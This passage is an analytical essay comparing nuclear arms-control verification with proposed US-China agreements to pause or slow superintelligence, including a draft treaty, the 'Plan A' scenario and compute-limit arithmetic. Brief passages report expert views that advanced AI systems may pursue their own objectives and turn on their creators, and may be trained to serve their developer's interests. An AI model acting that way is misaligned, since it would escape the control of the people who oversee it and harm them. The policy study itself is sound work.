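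## Nuclear arms control without a common ruler

Exit clauses and voting rules can let governments correct an authority after they create it. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without creating an authority that could overrule them. They agreed on limits, checked each other's compliance, and mostly kept to what they had agreed.

### Restraint between anarchy and hierarchy

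In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are unsafe both under anarchy, where nobody restrains armed rivals, and under hierarchy, where an unrestrained ruler restrains everyone else. He calls the alternative "negarchy", which a review published by the Carnegie Council explains as an order that comes mainly from the parties restraining each other.

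His historical example is the American Union between 1787 and 1861. The federal government had no monopoly of legitimate force, since the states kept their own militias, but the states had given up too much independence to count as separate countries. The states stayed at peace with each other for over 70 years, until the arrangement collapsed into a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. The arrangement also protected slavery. Rules that stop a central government from overruling its members make it harder to stop those members from oppressing their own people.

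Deudney thinks that the area in which people need such restraint grows as weapons reach further. That area is now the whole planet, because a ballistic missile can hit almost any place on Earth within an hour (Deudney 2024, *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*). He proposes a "mutually restraining world government" that would not have overwhelming force. Campbell Craig of Cardiff University explains the reasoning in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, an essay on Deudney's work. Ordinary states have armies and strong executives partly because they face foreign enemies. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the parts that make a state dangerous to its citizens.

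Craig doubts that this would work. A world body without a monopoly on heavy weapons could not stop a nuclear power that broke the rules. Authoritarian governments would also see Deudney's liberal institutions as disguised American rule, much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. Craig notes that in 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be good enough. He concludes that only a world state holding all the nuclear weapons could end the danger. But he adds that governments will not accept a world state that one of them dominates, so his own remedy faces much the same obstacle.

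The Joint Chiefs were thinking about giving up the bomb completely, which requires far more assurance than a limit does. If two countries have no nuclear weapons, one that secretly builds five can threaten the other with destruction, but if each has 1,500, five hidden weapons make almost no difference. This helps explain why the superpowers could agree on limits, which left both able to retaliate, after failing to agree on abolition.

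### The bargain over who may have the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised disarmament talks to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. It also confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, which mattered because many of them wanted reactors, but they must place all their nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection.

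Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that this treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Under the 1946 plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped developing nuclear weapons while it was still behind the United States.

The Agency's basic work resembles an audit. Each government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind. They aim to detect in time the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. The Agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

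An audit is less useful against a government that hides part of its programme. Iraq secretly worked on a bomb while inspectors were checking its declared material, and they learned the extent of the work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and swab for traces of uranium. More than 130 countries have brought the protocol into force, but the treaty does not require them to.

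The Agency may also request a special inspection if it thinks a country's declarations are incomplete. In 1993 it asked to see two North Korean sites that might have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea refused, and the inspectors could not force their way in. If a country refuses, the Agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

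The Agency depends on its members for money and access, and it has no police. These limits keep it from becoming an oppressive authority, but it cannot stop a government that is determined to build a bomb and willing to accept the penalties.

### How the superpowers counted each other's weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their first agreements from a distance. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in 1972 to a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Satellite photographs could show a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carried, so the negotiators limited silos and submarine launch tubes. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

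Both countries kept to the limit on launchers but fitted more warheads to each missile, so their arsenals continued to grow. Limiting what inspectors can see may simply move the competition to whatever is hidden from them. Deudney notes that "nuclear arms control" has never mainly controlled the weapons themselves. The main treaties covered missiles and bombers, which are much larger than warheads and easier to find.

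| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections at bases, and a permanent watch at one missile factory in each country |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 long-range warheads each, under agreed counting rules | Data exchanges, signals from missile tests, and inspections |
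| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |

By the time of New START, inspectors could count warheads directly. They chose a missile at a base, and the hosts removed its nose cone and showed them the warheads under covers, so they could count the warheads without seeing the weapon's design. The two countries also told each other whenever they moved or converted a missile, so an inspector who found one in the wrong place would have had evidence of a breach.

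### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

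A simple example shows how little the science could settle. Suppose that the Soviet Union has 20 suspicious tremors a year, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognise a test when they visit its site. Their chance of catching at least one secret test is then:

| Secret tests in the year | With three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
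| 2 | 28% | 59% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Seven inspections would probably still miss a single test, so they would not satisfy anyone who wanted near-certainty. Even three would create a considerable risk of discovery for a government that needed a series of tests to develop a new weapon. The choice depended on how much a few undetected tests would matter and how much risk of discovery would deter a government from cheating. Daley describes both figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

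President Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought he had already conceded too much, since the United States had once asked for 20 inspections. Khrushchev believed that American officials had hinted they would settle for about three, and he resented being asked for more. He also feared that inspectors would spy, and UNSCOM's history in Iraq later showed that this fear was reasonable.

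The governments also had not settled how inspections would work or how to word the treaty. They gave up on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that August prohibited tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory. The nuclear powers then carried out more than 1,000 tests underground. A comprehensive ban followed in 1996 but has never entered into force.

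### What the treaties achieved

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is about 12,000 now. In March 1963, Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975. Today there are nine. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

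The treaties probably contributed more to some of these results than to others, and they did least to prevent nuclear war. Craig argues that no institution could have stopped governments from using nuclear weapons, and that they held back because they feared retaliation. Widespread revulsion at the weapons may also have helped. Arms control could make deterrence more stable, for example by letting both sides plan for a known number of enemy missiles, but it did not replace deterrence.

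Treaties contributed to the fall in warheads. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. But most of the fall in warheads came after the Cold War had ended, when neither country had much use for tens of thousands. START I required them to destroy launchers but not warheads. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty or inspections.

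The Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect is the hardest to measure, because the countries that joined it may have been the ones that least wanted the bomb. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection. In the 1970s and 1980s, American pressure stopped secret nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for defence. Kennedy's figures were a warning of what would happen if efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons failed, so they cannot be used to estimate what would have happened without this particular treaty. But the Agency's inspections gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, and Deudney points out that many countries could build one with reasonable effort and have chosen not to.

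Sceptics of arms control have a broader explanation. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Deudney quotes, thought arms control was "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible", meaning that rivals sign treaties only when they are already getting on well. History partly supports this, since the deepest cuts came when the Soviet Union was collapsing. But the test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and SALT I came while the United States was fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam.

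Some of the most durable agreements kept nuclear weapons out of places where nobody had yet put them, including Antarctica, orbit and the seabed. These agreements were comparatively easy to reach because no government had to give up a weapon it relied on. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative with a similar aim, whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology before today's choices limit what they can do. The history suggests that an early ban is easier only if governments do not yet expect to need what it prohibits, since the same governments that agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica were building thousands of missiles.

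### Accidents and luck

Deudney writes that later research has made the Cold War look more dangerous than it did at the time, and that scholars now treat "dumb luck" as central to how the world survived 1962. On 27 October of that year, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. The submarine had a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow. According to some of those on board, its exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

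In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single switch kept one of them from exploding. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

As with Bostrom's urn of inventions, survival so far is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of nuclear war has been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world had about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At the same annual risk, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for another century. Nobody knows the true figure, and it has surely varied.

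Governments' mutual restraint also did little to limit the power of those who controlled the weapons. Deudney thinks nuclear arsenals have made states more secretive, more despotic and less accountable to voters. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*), and most Americans are uncomfortable with this, according to polls. Power can therefore become concentrated even without a common authority, because each rival wants someone who can act within minutes.

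### Nuclear restraint in 2026

Deudney wrote in 2024 that the achievements of arms control were unravelling. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without legally binding limits. China never accepted such limits, and its arsenal roughly doubled to about 600 warheads between 2020 and 2025. Critics call the collapse a failure of arms control, while Deudney blames governments for abandoning measures that had made them safer. Both may be partly right, because a system that depends on its members' restraint has no other way to maintain limits when they lose interest.

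Iran is a harder case because the inspectors were doing much of what the treaty required of them. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the Agency's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites later that month.

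The attacks did what the Agency could not do, but they weakened verification. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who lost track of the enriched uranium. By July 2026, Arms Control Today was reporting that fighting had undermined American and Iranian pledges to end a war and restart nuclear talks. Other governments may conclude that staying in the treaty offers little protection, since North Korea left it, built nuclear weapons and has not been bombed.

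### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear restraint worked best when both sides could see what they were limiting, neither expected to escape retaliation, and nobody made money from the weapons. AI differs in all three respects, though sometimes by less than critics of the comparison suggest.

#### Uranium and chips

Mauricio Baker, whose analysis Hatz discusses, thinks that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying some nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on advanced chips, the nearest equivalent to uranium, and if governments develop the methods in advance. Daley adds that data centre operators could keep records of how they had used the chips. Chips might even produce cryptographic proof of how they had been used without revealing training secrets.

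Uranium inspectors mainly need to know where the uranium is and how enriched it is. The explosive isotope usually makes up no more than 5 per cent of the uranium in reactor fuel and about 90 per cent in a typical bomb, so a sample reveals a great deal about its owner's intentions. A chip looks the same whether it is running a shop's website or training a forbidden AI model, and it can switch from one to the other within a day. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to monitor continuously what the chips were doing.

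The amount of material needed is also less stable for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did when the Agency began its work, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability. If that requirement halved every year, a developer that needed 1,000 chips today would need about 30 in five years.

Theft makes the difference between nuclear weapons and AI larger. Hatz cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies penetrated even the highly secretive American bomb project. Yet the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a bomb. Someone who steals a finished AI model can run it immediately on suitable chips they already have.

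#### Counting warheads and judging capabilities

Inspectors can count warheads even when they are covered, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know how advanced their rivals are and will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence. A government might not know how capable its own system is until somebody finds a new way to use it.

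This is a serious problem for attempts to copy nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage by rivals would deter any state from aggressively trying to dominate the others through AI. It resembles mutual assured destruction, but instead of retaliating after an unmistakable attack, a government would have to act against a research programme before it succeeded, based on what its spies thought the programme might become. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* opposes relying on threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, which is closer to what Deudney has in mind.

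Mutual restraint needs verification too, and Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification make each other worse in AI. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. More detailed records would reassure each side but reveal more about the other's methods. Hiding the details would leave doubts, which domestic opponents could use to demand more access. Better AI tools would help inspectors detect cheating, but would also help them infer secrets from records that had once seemed harmless. The covers on the warheads solved a simpler version of this problem, because inspectors only needed to count the warheads.

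Hidden progress in AI might also matter far more than a few hidden warheads did. Daley concedes that if a large enough lead would give a lasting advantage, the leader would have little reason to join even a modest monitoring scheme. But if rivals can always catch up, AI looks more like the nuclear case, and early warning is useful to both sides. The prospects for mutual restraint therefore depend heavily on how long a lead would last, which nobody yet knows.

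#### Armies and companies

The missiles that the superpowers destroyed under the 1987 treaty had no civilian use, so businesses lost some military contracts but nobody had to give up a useful product. Limits on AI would affect hospitals, banks and software companies as well as armies, and inspectors would see both trade and military secrets. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI.

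Private companies also make decisions about AI of a kind that only governments made about nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares the president's power to launch a nuclear attack with the power of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei to release a model. Releasing a model does not directly kill anybody, but people may use it to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and whoever released it cannot control all of them. Nuclear policy has no real equivalent to selling the public a dangerous tool that can be improved. A treaty between governments would therefore work only if each could control its own companies, which neither superpower had to worry about with its missiles.

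Nuclear technology offers one useful precedent because, like AI, it has civilian uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used access to reactors to persuade countries to accept inspections, and several proposals that Hatz reviews would offer shared AI benefits in the same way. This could make an agreement attractive to countries that have no chance of leading in AI. But Hatz notes that a club of advanced states controlling access could also deepen global inequality, a complaint that countries without nuclear weapons have long made about the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes. AI's benefits would also be hard to separate from its dangers, because the same general model might design both medicines and poisons, whereas a country can have a power reactor without having a bomb.

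Commercial use of AI makes inspection easier in some ways. Companies publish results, rent computers to outsiders and employ people who change jobs, so a large civilian project is harder to keep secret than a weapons laboratory. Governments could lose this advantage if they developed AI in secret state projects, as they did nuclear weapons, and this secrecy is what most hinders agreement. Gibbons reports that an American congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later.

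#### Agreement about the danger

AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and experts still disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe. An opinion article in Persuasion argues that a superintelligent system would be an agent pursuing its own objectives rather than a tool like a nuclear weapon. If so, deterrence would be a poor guide, because it relies on each government controlling its own weapons. A rival's promise of restraint would also be less reliable if the rival could not control what it had built.

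But people can exaggerate how well governments understood the nuclear danger. Deudney notes that scientists did not discover the threat of nuclear winter until the 1980s. By then the superpowers had built most of their weapons. The scientists' calculations indicated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests across whole continents, so a large attack might be suicidal even if the victim never fired back. Much of the research drew on knowledge that the American military had funded in the hope of fighting better.

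Governments could therefore reach nuclear agreements without fully understanding the danger, as long as they shared enough fear to prefer some limit to none. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues for a détente based on AI arms control and compares the present with the nuclear race around 1960. If the comparison is right, it is not very comforting, because in 1960 the test ban was still three years away and SALT was 12, and the Cuban missile crisis came before both.

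The Cuban missile crisis helped produce the test ban and a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, so a frightening accident might also lead governments to agree about AI. But fear can also drive escalation, as it did when the United States responded to the first Soviet atomic bomb test in 1949 by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb.

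## Treaties to slow or halt the development of advanced AI

Two detailed plans describe how the United States and China could together hold back superintelligence. One is a draft treaty that would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The other is a scenario in which the two governments delay it by about ten years and spread less powerful AI widely in the meantime. Both rely on counting chips, and neither would create a world government. They differ on who decides what is allowed, who inspects, who enforces the rules and who can end the arrangement.

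### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for governments convinced of the danger. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that doubts anyone will learn to align superintelligence before somebody builds it. They think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that the halt must cover every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

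#### Limits on training

Nobody can reliably predict an AI model's abilities before it is trained, so the draft limits the arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must also both approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.

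The upper limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's technical staff could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

#### Monitoring of chips

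Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, and owners would keep their chips. A hidden cluster of this size could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

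Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Each country's authorities would look for the smaller clusters using sales records and interviews with technicians, but a government that wanted to hide some chips could search badly on purpose. New chips would be easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

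Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, install cameras, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could require slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so slow cables would let a data centre run models for customers but not train them. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off.

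#### Limits on research

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. The ban extends to teaching, funding and publishing. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor, although about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

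Their precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

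#### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. The director-general could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could propose amendments and attend a conference every three years, but only the Council could amend the treaty.

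Two governments can repeal a mistaken rule much faster than 190 can. But either one could also block its repeal, and the rest of the world could not outvote them.

The consensus rule also weakens inspections. A country suspected of cheating must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's request. But the Council can make that request only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block searches of their own sites. Baruch wanted to abolish a similar veto in 1946. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by giving both countries all the monitoring data, encouraging them to use their own spies and satellites, and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

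#### Force, and the right to leave

The draft lets a country take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military attack. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must publish its reasons. Other members promise not to retaliate, but this promise does not bind countries outside the treaty.

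The Council would review an attack only afterwards, and the draft's wording apparently prevents it from condemning the United States or China without that country's consent. The grounds for attack are also wide, because any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents. These attacks show that states are willing to use force against forbidden programmes, but inspectors lost access in both countries afterwards.

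The treaty has no end date. A member can leave after "extraordinary events" by giving 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke proposes. During that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines, and it can still be attacked if it later tries to build superintelligence. Most countries could therefore leave the treaty without escaping its restrictions, which makes this an entrenched authority even if its officials never abuse it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limits could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and the world had strong controls on misuse, but they don't specify the exact conditions.

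### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a different agreement through a story. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

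hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, gives the order of steps. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models for a time. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which means that the leading companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

Under Plan A, American auditors would work at declared Chinese sites, and Chinese auditors at American ones. Others would watch the chip factories to make sure new chips went to declared sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says this would let the United States audit at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, report that the equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

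#### Decisions without a global regulator

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and everyone else can see the results. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post, describes this openness as the main way the countries decide on rules. If published research reveals a dangerous training method, other governments can press for a ban. In the scenario, a method is banned if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

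Kokotajlo compares this with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even though their governments distrusted each other. But they had a common enemy whose armies everyone could see.

#### The mutual ability to destroy compute

Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so if the agreement failed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as many chips as before. To prevent this, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added since the deal. One method is a kill switch controlled by the rival, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

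This is a clever answer to the problem of exit, because a country that secretly prepared to leave would lose the chips it had gained. It would still have whatever it had learned, however. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, each surviving chip could do as much after five years as 243 chips could at the start. Destroying hardware would therefore restore only part of the original position, and total research transparency would have given everybody the better methods.

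#### Measures to spread power

Scher and colleagues would halt AI development everywhere near its present level, while Plan A would let companies and countries behind the leader catch up. Kokotajlo wants several companies in several countries to reach similar capabilities, so that no executive or president controls the only powerful AI. Publishing research should also reveal whether a company has trained its systems to serve the company's interests.

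The scenario still involves enormous change. In the mid-2030s the world pauses AI development at systems that outperform top experts, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for compute, and the proceeds fund a dividend for every citizen. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

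Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, but he thinks every alternative is worse. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

| | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Plan A | US–Chinese agreements of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China together | Each government, under pressure from the others | Each government for itself |
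| Who inspects | Technical staff, American and Chinese inspectors, spies | Foreign auditors, and anyone who reads the research | No inspections announced |
| Who enforces | Any member, by force as a last resort | Each rival, by destroying the other's new compute | Nobody |
| Who can end it | The two Council members together | Either power, if it accepts the loss of new compute | Either, at any time |

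### Privacy and open models

Critics of Plan A fear that it would help governments spy on their own people. Auditors would need physical access to almost every large data centre, including the cables that carry its traffic. A government with that access could read what people ask AI systems, which in the scenario they use for business, politics and nearly everything else.

The plan includes a privacy rule under which companies would store no record of some conversations, but it caps the computing power covered by a full guarantee at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. A weaker guarantee could cover another 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have none, which is 99.9 per cent of the total if all three caps were reached. The plan would also ban the release of more advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines or through a company they trust.

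One defender, who co-wrote the plan, replied that privacy would be worse in most other futures, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He added that the plan would still work fairly well if it dropped the ban on open models and allowed much more private use. Another defender pointed out that governments can already demand records from AI companies. He also expected European governments to create reliable protections against spying on one another, which might benefit private customers too.

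A critic answered that the American government currently needs a reason to demand a company's records, and that direct access to the hardware would remove that requirement. The critic also compared open models to strong encryption, which benefits everyone even if few people use it, because anyone can switch to it if their government turns against them.

The author's offer to drop the ban matters because it means the ban is not essential to slowing AI down. Dropping it carries a risk, though. Another participant expected terrorists to use open models to engineer pandemics, and the author hoped that better defences would be ready in time.

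The plan gives the two powers strong reasons to keep their promises to each other but much weaker reasons to keep their promises to citizens. China risks losing its new data centres if it breaks the limits on training, but the United States might not object if China reads its citizens' conversations, especially if the United States is doing the same. Competition between countries would help a German company that could move its business elsewhere, but would do little for a Chinese dissident.

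Scher and colleagues' treaty would need less access to conversations, because its inspectors mainly have to distinguish training from ordinary use, but it would put many researchers under observation. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow mandates, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse for freedom, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This argument matters most to people who think somebody could control it. Scher and colleagues mostly expect that nobody could, in which case the alternative to their treaty is extinction rather than tyranny.

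### Whether verification gives states a reason to stay

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken an agreement but does not give that country a reason to keep complying. A shared fear of uncontrolled AI does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who gains from the delay. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Friedman thinks Washington is least likely to accept. But an agreement that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

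The strength of this objection depends on which game the two countries are playing. In an assurance game, inspectors who remove each side's suspicion of the other give both a reason to stay in the treaty. In a prisoner's dilemma they do not, and knowing that the rival is holding back may make cheating more attractive.

Over the course of a long agreement, an assurance game could also become a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model, this happens when the shared harm from racing falls far enough. If alignment research went well, a government might decide that racing had become much less dangerous and leave the agreement before others agreed that the danger had passed.

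Kokotajlo answers that AI threatens its owner in a way that nuclear weapons do not. He thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who made them. He also thinks Americans should fear that a president could use superintelligence to end democracy. If leaders came to share these fears, they would have strong reasons to stay in a treaty. Friedman objects that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI they controlled to stronger AI in an international system that exposed their secrets.

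#### The danger of holding data centres hostage

In the scenario, some Chinese data centres are in Canada and some American ones are in Mongolia, where the rival can destroy them more easily. Friedman fears this would encourage seizure, sabotage or a hasty attack during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies partly on weapons that survive a first strike, but these data centres would be easy to destroy.

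Kill switches might be more stable than he suggests. If China destroyed America's new chips, the United States could still use its own switch, which would not depend on American data centres surviving. But this would work only if China had not already disabled the switch, and a government planning to cheat would have a strong reason to try.

The two countries might also depend on AI to different degrees. Suppose losing the new chips would cost the United States 40 per cent of its income and China 15 per cent. China could then threaten to destroy the chips to win a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Destroying chips need not kill anybody, so the threat would be easier to believe than a nuclear one, and easier to carry out.

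Critics also note that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous. They want the plan to include a procedure for settling such disputes before anyone uses the switch. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation, and invited people to suggest a better one. Scher and colleagues provide a procedure with deadlines of hours and days, but it ends in a Council where both powers have a veto. Under both plans, Washington and Beijing could resolve a serious disagreement only by bargaining or force.

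#### Other countries and unfinished tools

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply chain, and Friedman expects them to demand security guarantees, exemptions and money. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

The verification technology is not ready either. According to Friedman, Plan A's own assessment acknowledges that many of the systems do not exist, and that important work on them has not begun or is behind schedule. The scenario nevertheless moves from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Plan A estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

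Friedman would start with smaller steps: advance notices, limited visits to civilian data centres, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. These steps are easier to reverse and would reveal less to a rival, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, as Kokotajlo does, has reason to think these steps are too slow.

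### Why compute limits age badly

A limit on training computation becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, their upper limit would age as follows:

| Years after the start | FLOP needed for what 10²⁴ achieved at first | H100s that could do it in two years |
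|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | About 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | Less than 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | About a fifth of one |

After a little over four years, a developer could produce a model as capable as the ones the treaty had banned while staying below even the lower threshold, and so would not need permission. If the yearly factor were six, this would take about two and a half years.

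Governments could lower the limits to keep up, but they would have to monitor ever smaller machines. By the third year they would need to register individual chips instead of clusters, and eventually monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

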